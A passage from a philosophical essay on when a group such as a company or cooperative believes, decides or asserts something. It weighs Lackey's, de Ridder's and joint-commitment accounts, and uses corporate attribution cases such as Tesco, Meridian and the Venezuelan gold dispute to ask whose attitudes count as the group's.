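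Under this rule, a tobacco company could escape the charge of lying when it says that smoking is harmless, even if all its directors think smoking is harmful. Suppose its three directors agree that smoking is harmless if and only if it does not cause cancer, does not cause heart disease and is not addictive. The first thinks that its only harm is cancer, the second that it is heart disease, and the third that it is addiction. Each premise has the support of two directors, so the company believes that smoking is harmless. On Lackey's analysis the company does not believe this, because none of its directors do.

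### Objections to Lackey's account

Broncano-Berrocal doubts that the case of the English department supports the second clause. He credits Aidan McGlynn with suggesting that the two halves of the department don't share a belief, since they mean different things by "best candidate". He also offers a case in which the clause seems to give the wrong result. Three students measure the angles of a triangle on the board. One correctly finds that each is 60 degrees, one misreads them as 61, and the third has a defective protractor that shows 62. All three conclude that the angles are equal and that the triangle is therefore equilateral. Because their measurements conflict, Lackey's account implies that the group does not believe the triangle is equilateral. If the students then measure the sides correctly, she must say that they have formed a new group belief, when it seems more natural to say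 that they have better evidence for a belief they already had.

Lackey could reply that a difference of a degree or two is not a *substantive* incoherence, but she would then need to explain which differences are. Broncano-Berrocal does not claim to have refuted her, since he distrusts arguments that rest only on intuitions about cases. He thinks the need to distinguish a group's beliefs from its lies is a better argument for summative accounts because it is theoretical.

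In *Group Belief for a Reason*, Brown (2022) asks a different question, about what a group's belief is based on. Suppose 60 of a museum's 100 guards believe that a guard is planning a theft. Twenty suspect Albert, twenty suspect Bernard, and twenty suspect Cecil. Lackey holds that the guards as a group justifiably believe that one of them is planning a theft, but Brown points out that she doesn't say what the group's reason is. The reason matters because the guards might learn that Albert was only planning a surprise party. That would undermine the group's belief if it rested on the suspicion of Albert, but not if it rested on the suspicion of Bernard. Choosing one of the three reasons would be arbitrary. If the group's reason is that all three men are planning thefts, no guard has that reason. Brown concludes that a group can believe something for a reason that none of its members has.

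Almost everyone in the debate assumes that the attitudes of a group's members are enough to fix the attitudes of the group. Epstein (2022), in *Why group mental states are not exhaustively determined by member states*, argues that this is false of most groups. He compares groups to art collections. The Barnes Collection consists of about 4,000 objects, but it exists partly because Albert Barnes collected them, and he played no part in making the paintings. Epstein also argues at greater length that a group's attitudes have to fit its actions to do their job, and that because those actions depend partly on facts outside the members' minds, the attitudes must too. He ascribes the assumption that members' attitudes are enough to Gilbert and Tuomela as well, so his argument gives no reason to prefer their accounts to Lackey's.

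Defenders of joint acceptance have also answered a parallel argument of Lackey's about justified belief. Suppose the directors of Philip Morris decide, purely for financial reasons, to accept that all the scientists who study smoking are liars. If joint acceptance is enough to give a group a reason, the company has a reason to dismiss their studies. Schwengerer, in *An Anchored Joint Acceptance Account of Group Justification*, replies that joint acceptance gives a group only provisional justification, which can't exceed the justification it would have if it held the evidence it ought to hold. Philip Morris ought to take account of the studies because its members know about them. Schwengerer admits that this brings his account closer to Lackey's, since what the members know limits how much justification their agreement can provide.

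### De Ridder's repair

De Ridder thinks Lackey gave up too soon on connecting joint commitment with truth. A person's belief may be false, or the product of wishful thinking, but it must at least seem true to her. De Ridder looks for a condition that plays the same role in a group.

The simplest proposal is that all the operative members must believe the claim themselves, as well as being jointly committed to it. This gives the right answer in both of Lackey's cases, but it means a group cannot believe something that its operative members do not. Joint commitment theorists developed their account largely to allow for such beliefs.

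De Ridder therefore applies the condition to the procedure. On his revised account, a group believes a claim if and only if its operative members are jointly committed to believing it as a body, and each believes that the procedure they used to form this commitment is reliable, meaning likely to lead to true results. In his example, a philosophy department wants to know whether joining a larger humanities school would help it survive budget cuts. Its members pool what they know, correct misunderstandings, score the pros and cons in a table, and adopt the option that comes out best. They all think this is a good way to find out, because each of them has only some of the relevant information, so the department believes the result.

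The tobacco directors know that choosing a position to protect profits is no way to find out whether smoking is harmful, so their company doesn't believe its position. The oil company doesn't believe its position either, for the same reason. The search committee believes that Alice is the best candidate if its members think voting is a good way to discover who is best, but not if they voted only to avoid a quarrel.

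For De Ridder, it is enough that the members would call the procedure reliable if asked and have no reason to think otherwise, even if they have never considered the matter. But they must think it reliable for this question and on this occasion. A board that makes good decisions about budgets may be a poor judge of soil, and a department that usually votes sensibly may not do so when its members have been drinking.

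A referee suggested a harder case, in which the tobacco directors have excellent evidence that smoking increases the risk of heart disease, but find a respected academic who doubts it and let his opinion settle the company's. Since he is generally reliable, the company seems to pass the test even though it is trying to deceive the public. De Ridder replies that the result depends on how the directors weigh the academic's opinion against their own evidence. If they think their evidence is better, they don't regard deferring to him as reliable on this question, and the company doesn't believe the link is doubtful. If they think he must know something they don't, the company does believe it, even though the directors set out to lie. The second result is less strange than it sounds, because directors who trusted him that much would probably change their own minds too.

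Members of any group that meets the condition face the same pressure, because someone who thinks a procedure was reliable has a strong reason to believe its result. She may still dissent if she thinks it went wrong this time through bad luck, or if she can't bring herself to believe the result, but de Ridder accepts that this will be unusual. His account still differs from a summative one, on which the group believes a claim because its members do. On his account, members typically come to believe the claim because their group reached it in a way they trust.

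The repair also answers the objection, which Raul Hakli developed in most detail, that groups can choose what to accept but nobody can choose what to believe. The tobacco directors can choose their company's position, but they can't choose to think they reached it reliably. A group that knows how a vote will go under a procedure it trusts might still pick that procedure for its result. De Ridder compares this to reading a book that has turned all your like-minded friends into vegetarians. You can decide to read it, knowing what will happen, but you can't then decide what to believe about eating animals.

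On this view, as de Ridder admits, genuine group belief is rarer than defenders of joint commitment had thought. Groups adopt many positions for the sake of compromise, publicity or prudence, and people loosely call these beliefs. This consequence seems acceptable, because we can still use the positional account to identify which positions are the group's and who must act on them, without claiming that the group believes them all.

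### What ordinary people say about groups

Both sides appeal to what people would ordinarily say, and some psychologists have tested what people do say. In *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents*, Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014) gave questionnaires to 116 Yale students and faculty outside a dining hall. Each participant read eight short stories about groups. After each story, some participants said whether the group had a certain attitude, others whether any of its members had it, and the rest whether each member had it. They answered on a scale from 1 ("No") to 7 ("Yes").

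In four of the stories, the members shared an attitude that had nothing to do with the group. For instance, the members of an organization that opposes the death penalty also start a historical society with the same membership. Participants were much less willing to say that the group had the attitude than that its members did. These stories are close to Gilbert's example of the two committees, and the result counts against Lackey's willingness to say that a committee can believe things outside its business. But the historical society example is about what the society wants rather than what it believes.

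The other four stories described attitudes that a group could have without its members having them. In one, some members of a community association love punk and hate classical music, others have the opposite tastes, and the association settles on classic rock. In another, an organization builds a space shuttle although nobody in it works on every part. Participants tended to ascribe the attitude to the group, with average answers above the midpoint of the scale, and were much less willing to ascribe it to the members. Whether they were asked about the group or its members accounted for about 62% of the variation in their answers.

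These results make it hard to maintain that people always mean the members when they talk about a group's mind, but they are weaker evidence about belief. Choosing classic rock may be enough to show that an association prefers it, since a group can settle what it wants by choosing, and people can divide the knowledge of how to build a shuttle among themselves. The participants were mostly young and all came from one university, and none of the stories varied the leaders' views separately from those of ordinary members. A direct test of Lackey's argument would keep the official position the same, vary who believes it, and tell participants whether the board was trying to find out the truth.

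In a second experiment, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people as they read statements such as that a man, or a food company, "was sure that rutabaga production was going down". Three brain regions that are usually active when people think about other people's minds were more active for both kinds of statement than for statements with no person or group in them, with no significant difference between the man and the company. The researchers found the same pattern when participants predicted whether the man or the company would recall contaminated asparagus or cover up the problem. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have been thinking of the company's individual members. The scans also measure only how people think about groups, so they can't show whether a group's position is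 a belief.

### Two delegates out of nine

The accounts disagree about whether the cooperative believes that its field is unsafe for housing:

| Account | What it requires | Does the cooperative believe the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuomela's positional account | The delegates accept it in their positions | It is the cooperative's view, though in Tuomela's later work an acceptance and not a belief |
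| Gilbert | A joint commitment to believe it as a body | Yes, if the members authorized the board to commit them |
| Lackey | A significant percentage of the delegates believe it, on compatible grounds | Probably not |
| De Ridder | A joint commitment, formed by a procedure that the delegates think reliable | Only if they trusted the procedure |
| Shokri | A sufficient majority of all the members believe it, in light of considerations tied to the group | No |

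Lackey doesn't say what percentage is significant, and two out of nine is about 22%. Brown points out that if 20% were enough, a group could easily have contradictory beliefs, since another 20% might believe the opposite. If two other delegates believed the ground is sound, the cooperative would believe both that the field is safe and that it isn't. Requiring more than half would prevent this, and the safety claim falls well short of that.

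Whether the cooperative lied depends on the other seven delegates. Suppose they think the ground is safe and voted for the claim that it is unsafe to deter developers, because they would rather sell to a farmer. Then the cooperative believes that the field is safe, and the neighbour is right to call the statement a lie. If the seven had the same motive but had never wondered about the ground, the cooperative resembles the oil company. If they were undecided and voted for the claim as a precaution, in case somebody got hurt, they did care about the truth, and the manager worded the statement badly. She should have said that the cooperative was *treating* the field as unsafe.

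Even if all nine delegates believed the claim, Lackey might not count the cooperative's belief as justified. As Brown summarizes her account, a group's belief is unjustified if disclosing the evidence that its members have, or should have had, would undermine it. This includes the evidence of non-operative members. The soil engineer who tested the field and found it sound has no say in the cooperative's position, but her results could still make its belief unjustified.

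On de Ridder's account, whether the cooperative believes its position depends on how the board reached it. Suppose the delegates had agreed to adopt whatever a qualified surveyor reported, and he reported that the field was unsafe. If all nine thought this was a reliable way to find out, the cooperative believes that the field is unsafe, even though seven of them remain unconvinced. But people who trust a surveyor's report usually come to believe what it says, so the fact that seven delegates don't is some evidence that they never trusted the procedure.

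## Which members count as operative: written rules, recognition and control

Lackey and de Ridder disagree about what has to be true of the nine delegates before the cooperative believes that its field is unsafe. Neither explains why these nine people's attitudes are the ones that matter. Tuomela does, since on his view the cooperative's authority system gives the board the power to settle the question. But he allows an authority system to be formal or informal, so his definition doesn't determine who is operative when a group's written rules give authority to one person and everybody acts as if someone else has it.

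We could identify a group's operative members from its rules, which usually name the people who may decide. We could also look at whom members and outsiders treat as having authority, often without having read any rules, or at who actually controls what the group does, with or without authority. In most organizations these are largely the same people, so the difference seldom matters.

Suppose that in the cooperative they are not the same. A retired property developer, neither a member nor elected, dominates the board as its unofficial adviser. He telephones the delegates before each meeting to tell them how to vote, and they always obey. He arranged for the sale of the field to pass by 5 votes to 4 so that it would look like a real disagreement. The other members have never heard of him.

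### An organization chart and rules for recognizing decisions

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French gave the best-known version of the rule-based answer, as part of an argument that corporations are moral agents. He holds that every corporation has an internal decision structure, which consists of an organization chart and a set of rules for recognizing a decision as the company's. The chart sets out the positions and who answers to whom. Some of the rules cover procedure, such as who has to vote and how, and others cover policy. French thinks that a company has general aims and beliefs, and that it acts for its own reasons when its decision carries them out.

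French imagines three executives of Gulf Oil deciding whether the company should join a uranium cartel. They have many reports, contingency plans and legal opinions from people lower down, whose personal motives have mostly dropped out as the papers passed between departments. The three executives vote. Because the company's organization chart assigns them this decision and its rules provide for a vote, we can describe the same event either as three people voting or as Gulf Oil deciding. Each executive may have private reasons for his vote, but the company's reason comes from its policy.

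On this account, the cooperative has sold its field, because the delegates hold the seats with the power to sell and voted in the proper way. The adviser is not on the chart. French could still deny that the cooperative sold the field for its own reasons, if the adviser's purpose was to get cheap land for a friend and the sale served none of the cooperative's policies.

French borrowed the idea of a recognition rule from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. For Hart, a legal system depends on a rule by which officials tell which other rules are valid law. That rule exists because officials accept and use it, not because another document makes it valid. Similarly, a company's written rules settle who decides only while people go on treating them as the rules. Suppose the handbook lets a purchasing committee choose the suppliers, but the committee last met ten years ago, and everyone has since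 ordered from whichever firms the finance director picked. Someone who wants to know which supplier the company has chosen should ask the finance director.

### The washing powder and the store manager

Courts have had to be more exact, because a company can go unpunished, and its victims uncompensated, if nobody's state of mind counts as the company's. Many laws apply only to someone who knew a fact, intended a result or failed to take care. In 1915 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide whether a company was itself at fault for the loss of a cargo after its ship's badly maintained engines failed and the ship ran aground. Viscount Haldane identified Mr Lennard, who managed the ship, as the company's "directing mind and will". In 1956 Lord Denning compared a company to a human body, with directors and managers as the brain and other employees as only the hands that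 do the work.

The House of Lords took a narrow view of whose state of mind counts as a company's in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). In September 1969 a poster in the window of Tesco's Northwich store advertised giant packets of washing powder for 2s. 11d., a shilling off. A pensioner, Thomas Coane, could find only full-price packets and had to pay 3s. 11d. The special packets had run out the evening before, and an assistant had filled the shelf with ordinary ones without telling the manager, Mr Clement. Clement had not checked the shelf, although he had written "All special offers O.K." in his record book that morning.

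The magistrates fined Tesco £25 for giving a misleading indication of the price. The law provided a defence if the offence was due to "another person" and the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions. Tesco blamed Clement, so the question was whether he was another person or, for this purpose, Tesco.

Clement had a lot of control. He was responsible for the store's displays and price markings and had about 60 people under him, and the prosecution argued that he was "king" in his own shop. But he was one of several hundred managers, and he ranked below a branch inspector, an area controller, a regional director and the board. The Lords held that he was a person other than Tesco, that Tesco had set up a proper system for avoiding such mistakes, and that it was not guilty.

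Lord Reid's reasoning depends on a distinction between acting *for* a company, as its servant or agent, and acting *as* the company. When someone acts as the company, he says, that person's mind is the company's mind. Normally the board, the managing director and perhaps some other senior officers act as the company. People who carry out their orders do not, even if they have some discretion. But if the board delegates part of its work to someone with full discretion to act independently of it, that person also acts as the company within the limits of the delegation.

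Lord Diplock came closer to a pure theory of written rules. To find out who exercises a company's powers, he thought, "the obvious and the only place to look" is its constitution, together with anything the directors or shareholders have done under it. He complained that people had begun to treat Denning's image of brain and hands as a test in its own right. He and Reid also read Denning's case differently. Reid says that the directors met once a year and left the business to others, and that the court rightly treated the intention of these people, who actually managed the business, as the company's. Diplock says that the case was about directors, who counted because the articles gave them the company's powers.

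Diplock could not follow his own method in the *Tesco* case, since nobody had produced the company's articles in evidence. He inferred that Clement's position was "too lowly" for the board to have entrusted him with its powers. He was surely right, but he relied on how the company worked.

Hansard (1971) records that in May 1971 the MP Mr Fletcher-Cooke asked what the government would do about the decision. The minister said it would do nothing, because he thought the decision had not significantly affected the protection the Act gave. Fletcher-Cooke protested that when Parliament passed the Act, nobody had imagined that a large firm could escape liability by blaming one of its managers. He had a point about large firms in general, because the more layers a company puts between its board and its shops, the fewer of its employees' failures count as its own on this test. The result in this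 case was less unfair, because the law allowed prosecutors to charge Clement.

The judgment is consistent with Clement settling some matters for Tesco. If he had decided to stack the soap by the door, Tesco would have been displaying its soap by the door. On Tuomela's account, he was an operative member on that matter but not on the company's system for preventing false prices. The Lords were deciding whose carelessness counted as Tesco's, and a manager can have authority over a display without his carelessness counting as the company's.

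### An investment officer and a board that did not know

The Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, gave a more flexible answer in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). Meridian was an investment management company in Hong Kong. In 1990 its chief investment officer, Koo, and a senior portfolio manager joined a scheme to take over a cash-rich New Zealand company. They used funds that Meridian managed to help buy 49 per cent of the target's shares, and planned to repay Meridian with the target's own money. The target's independent directors blocked this, and the scheme collapsed.

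New Zealand law required anyone who knew that they held a substantial stake in a listed company to give notice of it. Meridian had not done so. Its board and managing director had known nothing about the purchase, so the company argued, in effect, that it had not known either. The New Zealand Court of Appeal rejected this because it thought Koo was Meridian's directing mind and will. The Privy Council also ruled against Meridian, but held that it didn't matter whether that description fitted Koo.

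In his judgment, Lord Hoffmann explains how one person's act or knowledge becomes a company's. Normally we look to the company's constitution and to company law, under which, for example, a board's vote is the company's decision. We also apply the general rules of agency, which let employees and representatives act for a company as they might for an individual. Occasionally, applying these rules would defeat the purpose of a law. A court must then work out whose act or knowledge the makers of that law meant to count as the company's.

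The notice rule was meant to tell the market quickly who was buying up a company. If only the board's knowledge counted, a firm could delay giving notice by paying as little attention as possible to its own fund managers. Under this law, a company therefore knows about its stake when the person who acquired it with the company's authority knows. Hoffmann contrasts this with a driver who kills someone by driving a company's lorry recklessly. The company authorized him to drive, but it doesn't follow that the company is guilty of manslaughter.

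Hoffmann's general point in *Meridian* is that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only the applicable rules. To say that a company cannot do something means that nobody's act would count, under those rules, as the company doing it. The search for one person whose mind is the company's therefore looks misguided. A lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018) credits Hoffmann with ending the canonical status of Haldane's phrase by explaining that Haldane had been speaking about the facts in front of him.

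The same person's knowledge can therefore count as the company's for one purpose and not for another. Koo's knowledge counted as Meridian's when the regulator asked why the company had not given notice. But if Meridian had sued Koo for misusing its funds, he could hardly have argued in his defence that the company had known all along. The UK Supreme Court refused dishonest directors a defence of roughly that kind in 2015.

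This is awkward for any philosopher who hopes to infer a company's beliefs from the law. Under the ruling, Meridian must answer as someone who knew, but that doesn't establish that it had a belief about its stake in the sense that interested Lackey. A defender of her account might still get the same result by treating Koo as an operative member for share purchases. The judgment does undermine the assumption that a company has a fixed set of operative members whose attitudes count on every question.

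### The senior manager test

English judges did not widely apply Hoffmann's flexible approach to crimes. The IndiaCorpLaw blog post *Court of Appeal* describes *Tesco* as the default rule in criminal law and *Meridian* as an exception for statutes that require it. The default made large companies hard to convict. Mondaq's *Beyond The Directing Mind* recounts a 2018 case against Barclays in which two judges refused to treat individual executives' conduct as the bank's because the executives could not act independently of the board.

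Parliament intervened in 2023. According to Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, this was the first time it had made significant changes to the common law principles of corporate criminal liability. Section 196 of that Act, *Attributing criminal liability for economic crimes to certain bodies*, makes an organization guilty of a listed offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. (Apparent authority is authority that an outsider may reasonably infer from the organization's own conduct.) A senior manager is an individual who plays a significant role in either of two things:

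- making decisions about how to manage or organize the whole or a substantial part of the organization's activities, or
- actually managing or organizing the whole or a substantial part of them.

The list covered economic crimes such as fraud and bribery. Parliament has since replaced section 196 with a wider rule. National Law Review's *Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that the new section has been in force since 29 June 2026, covers criminal offences generally and leaves the older common law test in place. A company can't defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the offence, or that its board knew nothing. Prosecutors still have to prove that the manager committed the crime, and courts judge conduct before 29 June 2026 under the earlier law.

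Courts may take some time to settle who is a senior manager. Mondaq's *Corporate Criminal Liability Just Got Broader* (2026) notes that courts had decided no cases under the 2023 definition when the new Act adopted it. Lawyers also disagree about whether a company can be liable when it is the victim of its own manager's crime. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) advises that it can, while Mondaq's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) treats the question as open.

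The test moves away from Diplock's. Osborne Clarke's lawyers say it depends on actual influence over decisions, not on job titles or formal reporting lines. Control alone is not enough, however, because the manager must also have been acting within the scope of some authority. The adviser plays a very significant role in deciding how the cooperative manages its land, and the definition refers to "an individual", not to an employee. But if he commits fraud in connection with the sale, it is hard to see what authority he was acting within, since nobody gave him any and no outsider knows that he exists. Things might be different if the board had appointed him as its land consultant.

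### Two boards and one store of gold

When people disagree about which rules are in force, it is uncertain which members are operative, whether we judge by rules or by control. This happened at Venezuela's central bank, which had two boards for several years.

Nicolás Maduro claimed to have won Venezuela's 2018 presidential election, a claim that the opposition and many foreign governments rejected. In January 2019 Juan Guaidó, the head of the National Assembly, declared himself interim president, and the British government recognized him the following month. Guaidó then appointed a board for the central bank to rival the one that answered to Maduro. The central bank kept gold worth nearly $2 billion at the Bank of England. In 2020 Maduro's board asked for the release of some of it to pay for the country's response to the coronavirus pandemic. Guaidó's board told the Bank of England not to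 comply.

The Bank of England could not obey both of the boards claiming to run Venezuela's central bank. Each board claimed a legal basis for its appointment, and Venezuela's highest court had ruled against Guaidó. Maduro's board controlled the central bank's headquarters in Caracas and its everyday business there, while Guaidó's had little power inside the country.

In December 2021, the UK Supreme Court relied on the government's recognition of Guaidó, without deciding who was entitled to be president under Venezuela's constitution or who was really governing. Under the "one voice" principle, British courts accept the government's statement of whom it recognizes as a foreign head of state, so that the country doesn't take two positions at once. The Court of Appeal had wondered whether the government recognized Guaidó as the rightful president while still treating Maduro as the one who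 held power in fact. The Supreme Court found the government's position unambiguous and held that recognizing Guaidó as president ruled out any recognition of Maduro as president.

The court then considered whether Guaidó had validly appointed his board. English courts generally do not question the official acts of a foreign government within its own territory, and the judges held that this rule could protect Guaidó's appointments. The Supreme Court sent back to the Commercial Court the question of whether British courts should give effect to the Venezuelan judgments that had annulled those appointments. In July 2022 the Commercial Court decided against giving them effect, so Guaidó's board won at that stage. At the end of that year, the opposition legislators who had supported Guaidó voted to end his interim government.

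The British government did not make Guaidó's board the one that formed the central bank's views. Other governments went on dealing with Maduro, so if recognition by outsiders settled who a group's operative members are, the bank would have had one board in London and another in any capital that backed Maduro. It might then have had opposite intentions about the same gold, which is absurd. Recognition is still a sensible way to decide whose signature can release gold from a vault in London, because the Bank of England needed an answer that its own courts would uphold, even if that answer did not hold in Caracas.

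Epstein points out that outsiders often settle who belongs to a group without settling what the group thinks. The President and the Senate decide who sits on the US Supreme Court, but it doesn't follow that they determine the Court's opinions. Similarly, the British government's statement affected which people English courts would accept as the board, but not what those people wanted to do with the gold.

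Recognition by a group's own members is more fundamental, because it helps keep the rules in force. But in Venezuela, people inside the country also disagreed about who held office. Ludwig makes a spokesperson's role depend partly on her audience accepting it, but that doesn't help when one audience accepts her and another accepts her rival.

In the cooperative, by contrast, recognition clearly picks out the delegates. Members and outsiders all treat them as the people who decide, and nobody treats the adviser that way, because nobody knows about him. Suppose the secret comes out and the members don't mind. They start ringing him with their requests, the delegates announce his decisions at meetings, and after some years a member who complains about a decision is told she should have spoken to the adviser. By then he has authority under an informal rule that the members accept, though his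 influence over the votes may be the same as before. Since he is still not a member, he is better described as their proxy than as an operative member.

### The man behind the delegates

If the members find out about the adviser and do mind, they will probably say that he was running the cooperative. In one sense they will be right, because anyone who wanted to predict or change the board's vote would have done better to pay attention to him and ignore the delegates' speeches. An account that mentions only the official decision-makers leaves out what a journalist or regulator would most want to know.

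Still, his control does not replace the delegates' authority. He can sell the field only through the nine votes on the board, because his own opinion does not count. If the members elect nine different people next year, he will lose his power. Likewise, a man who bribes a jury may determine its verdict, but he does not become a juror, and the verdict stands until a court sets it aside. British company directors have a legal duty to exercise independent judgment, so delegates who vote on orders may be breaking the rules, but they have still voted.

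Control also comes in degrees. The adviser dictates every vote, the manager may shape many decisions by choosing which papers the delegates see, and the bank that holds the cooperative's mortgage can make some choices impossible. If everyone who strongly influenced the board were an operative member, the list would have no obvious end and would include people who have never thought about what the cooperative's view should be.

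The US Supreme Court faced a legal version of this problem in a case about the Janus group of mutual funds (opinion on FindLaw). An investment adviser, a separate company from the funds it served, was sued over false statements in the funds' prospectuses. The Court held that the adviser could not be liable under the rule against *making* an untrue statement, because the funds had made the statements. Mondaq's *Supreme Court curtails ability of plaintiffs to hold secondary actors liable* explains that shareholders could still try to sue such an adviser as a "controlling person" behind whoever did make the statement, and that the securities regulator could pursue it for aiding a fraud. The law thus distinguished making a statement from controlling its maker, and attached a separate kind of liability to each.

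British company law has a similar category, the shadow director, meaning someone whose directions or instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. Giving professional advice doesn't by itself make a person one. If the cooperative were a company, the retired developer would probably qualify and would then owe some of a director's duties. The category exists to stop people from having a director's power without the obligations, and it would not give him a vote.

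The adviser also makes it harder to say whether the cooperative lied about the field. Suppose he knows the ground is sound but tells the delegates that it is dangerous. They all trust him, so they believe the safety claim and adopt it. On Lackey's account, the cooperative believes what its manager tells the newspaper because its operative members do, and the adviser's knowledge doesn't count. So the cooperative did not lie to the neighbour who lost money, although it passed on the adviser's lie. That seems right about the delegates, but it would be a poor defence in court if the board habitually left all inquiries about land to the adviser and asked no questions. A judge who followed *Meridian* might then ask whether the law that protects the neighbour would serve its purpose if a board could stay ignorant so easily.

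### One criterion or several?

Each criterion works well for some questions and badly for others, as the cooperative shows:

| Question | What settles it | Answer for the cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Has the cooperative decided to sell the field? | The rules in force | Yes, because the board voted to sell |
| Whose signature can the buyer accept? | The rules, or recognition by the relevant court if people dispute the rules | That of anyone the board has authorized to sign |
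| Whom should a regulator investigate? | Control | The adviser, and the delegates who obeyed him |
| What did the cooperative know about the ground? | The purpose of asking | Only what the delegates knew, or perhaps what the adviser knew as well |

Hoffmann's remark suggests that once we have answered the practical questions in the table, no further criterion determines what the group's attitude really is. That may be right about a company's knowledge, which can enter through anyone whose job is to find things out. It is less convincing about decisions. The adviser's control worked through the board's votes, and the dispute over the gold was about who had been properly appointed to a board. In both cases we have to know which positions carry the power to decide before we can describe what somebody controls or what outsiders recognize.

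It therefore makes sense to reserve Tuomela's term for people who have authority under the rules a group actually follows, written or unwritten. This excludes the adviser, while his influence is secret, and a committee that survives only in an old handbook. Calling the adviser operative would obscure the complaint against him, which is that he settled the cooperative's affairs without authority. If the members discover his influence, they can't truthfully tell the buyer that the cooperative never decided to sell, but they can ask the nine delegates why they did as he told them, and then elect somebody else.

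## Statements a group did not authorize

The board settles the cooperative's affairs, but outsiders usually hear about them from the manager, who may say things the board never decided. Suppose the board has voted to sell the field but has never discussed a price. A reporter asks the manager about the price, and she says the cooperative wants £400,000. A farmer reads the article, thinks he can afford the field, and spends £2,000 on a survey.

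In naming that figure, the manager may have been making her best guess, ignoring an instruction to keep quiet about money, or trying to wreck a sale she disapproved of. Philosophers disagree about whether the cooperative has said that it wants £400,000, and about whether the answer depends on her reasons.

### Speaking together and speaking through someone

*Group Assertion* (Lackey 2017) distinguishes two ways a group can assert something. One is coordinated assertion, in which the members coordinate their actions so that they all reasonably intend to convey the claim together. Stranded tourists do this when they work together to spell out "We Need Help" in the sand, as do researchers who compose a sentence together in a shared document. If each researcher instead writes a separate part of an article, the result is only a collection of individual assertions.

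Authority-based assertion is much more common. A group asserts a claim in this way if and only if the claim belongs to some domain and a spokesperson, who need not be a member:

1. reasonably intends to convey the claim through the content of what she communicates,
2. has the authority to convey information in that domain, and
3. does so in virtue of her authority as the group's representative.

The first condition allows a group to communicate by nods and gestures, but Philip Morris could not tell the public its name by winking at people who had not agreed on a code. Under the second condition, someone with authority to discuss the safety of smoking does not speak for the company about its finances. The third excludes a spokesperson who tells his wife on holiday that the company ignored scientific evidence, because he is speaking as a husband.

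Lackey holds that a spokesperson can have authority that the members never accepted. Her strongest example against Ludwig is a recruit who joins a sexist police department only to undermine its policies. The nurse who took a hospital job in May at least had no objection to the hospital's arrangements, but this recruit rejects the department's policies from the start, so it seems empty to say that he accepts them by joining. Authority can also come from tradition or from a lack of objections. When a protester named Mary first tells the media what a crowd outside the dean's office wants, she is giving her own opinion of its views. If she does this day after day and nobody objects, she eventually speaks for the protesters. This authority is descriptive, so a bully can acquire it too.

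These conditions separate a rogue spokesperson from a bad one. A rogue either speaks outside her domain, such as by announcing that Philip Morris's favourite film is *Citizen Kane*, or does not aim to represent the group's view. A bad spokesperson aims to represent it but gets it wrong because she reasons poorly or did not listen at board meetings. The group can disown a rogue's statement because it is her own, but has to retract a bad spokesperson's statement because it is the group's. Lackey compares the difference to that between speaking under hypnosis and speaking while drunk.

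A group can therefore assert something that every member immediately protests. Lackey accepts this, because a person who hires a mediocre lawyer may likewise find that she has agreed to a settlement she did not want.

### An assertion that no individual makes

Her main conclusion is that a group can assert something that no individual asserts. In her example, Philip Morris hires an outside spokesperson and gives the spokesperson its official view, which is that smoking is safe, no matter what. A reporter asks whether smoking causes disease X, which nobody in the company has heard of, and the spokesperson says it does not. The company has then asserted this, though none of its members has.

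Lackey argues that when a spokesperson speaks for a group, the group makes the assertion. Someone has clearly made one, and what the spokesperson says lacks the usual features of assertion. People who assert something should have adequate grounds for it, but a department chair who reports her colleagues' hiring plans to the administration need not believe that the plans are sensible. She should convey what best reflects the department's view. She does not present herself as knowing that the claim is true, and anyone who challenges it should take the matter up with the department.

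Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, agrees that a spokesperson is not speaking in her own voice, but he thinks "assert" has an extended meaning when we say that someone asserted something through a spokesperson. The person represented need not do anything at the time, and could be asleep or dead. Applying the word to groups extends its meaning further, since on Ludwig's view a group has no voice of its own for the spokesperson to replace. He compares this to the legal fiction in which some jurisdictions issue an adopted child a new birth certificate naming the adoptive parents as the birth parents, so that the existing rules about parents apply to them.

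Ludwig can therefore reject Lackey's assumption that somebody must have made an assertion in the ordinary sense. The members have committed themselves, through the spokesperson, to acting on what she says. Lackey's argument does show that the burdens of the statement fall on the group's side and not on the spokesperson, but a further argument is needed to show that they fall on an agent distinct from the members.

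### How much of a statement belongs to the group

The two accounts also disagree about improvised statements. When a spokesperson chooses her own words, Ludwig attributes to the group only what it intended to convey and what follows straightforwardly from that. In 2015 Marie Harf of the US State Department told a television interviewer that she thought there were "a few stages" to defeating the Islamic State. A reporter could fairly say that the Obama administration had claimed to have a plan with several stages, but not that it had claimed that Harf thought there were several stages.

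A group can disavow a spokesperson's statement that goes beyond the spokesperson's brief, clearly contradicts it, or is more specific than anything the group intended. In 2017 President Trump's press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that even Hitler had not sunk to using chemical weapons, and nobody took the administration to be committed to this. Ludwig notes that this freedom is convenient, because a group can wait to see how a remark is received before deciding whether it was official.

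He makes two qualifications. If the group clearly knows about a remark and has had a chance to disavow it, its silence may count as endorsement. And if a group gives its spokesperson the power to make policy as well as explain it, she can make statements on its behalf that it never intended.

### Taking responsibility for someone else's words

Paterson (2019), in *Group speakers*, objects to looking for the group's intention at all. She rejects the view that the speaker is whoever has the communicative intention behind the words, meaning the intention to affect an audience partly by getting it to recognize that very intention. Her counterexample is a union negotiator who may accept or refuse offers as they come. The members don't learn what she says until afterwards, so the intention is hers, but the union is the one that accepts the deal.

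Paterson rejects the answer that the union had intended all along to accept if the employer met its demands, because intending to do something if a condition is met is not the same as doing it when the condition is met. A person can intend to take an umbrella whenever rain is forecast, then hear the forecast and leave it at home. The employer also has to recognize an intention to accept, and a good negotiator will not reveal the conditional plan, since the employer would then have no reason to offer more than the minimum.

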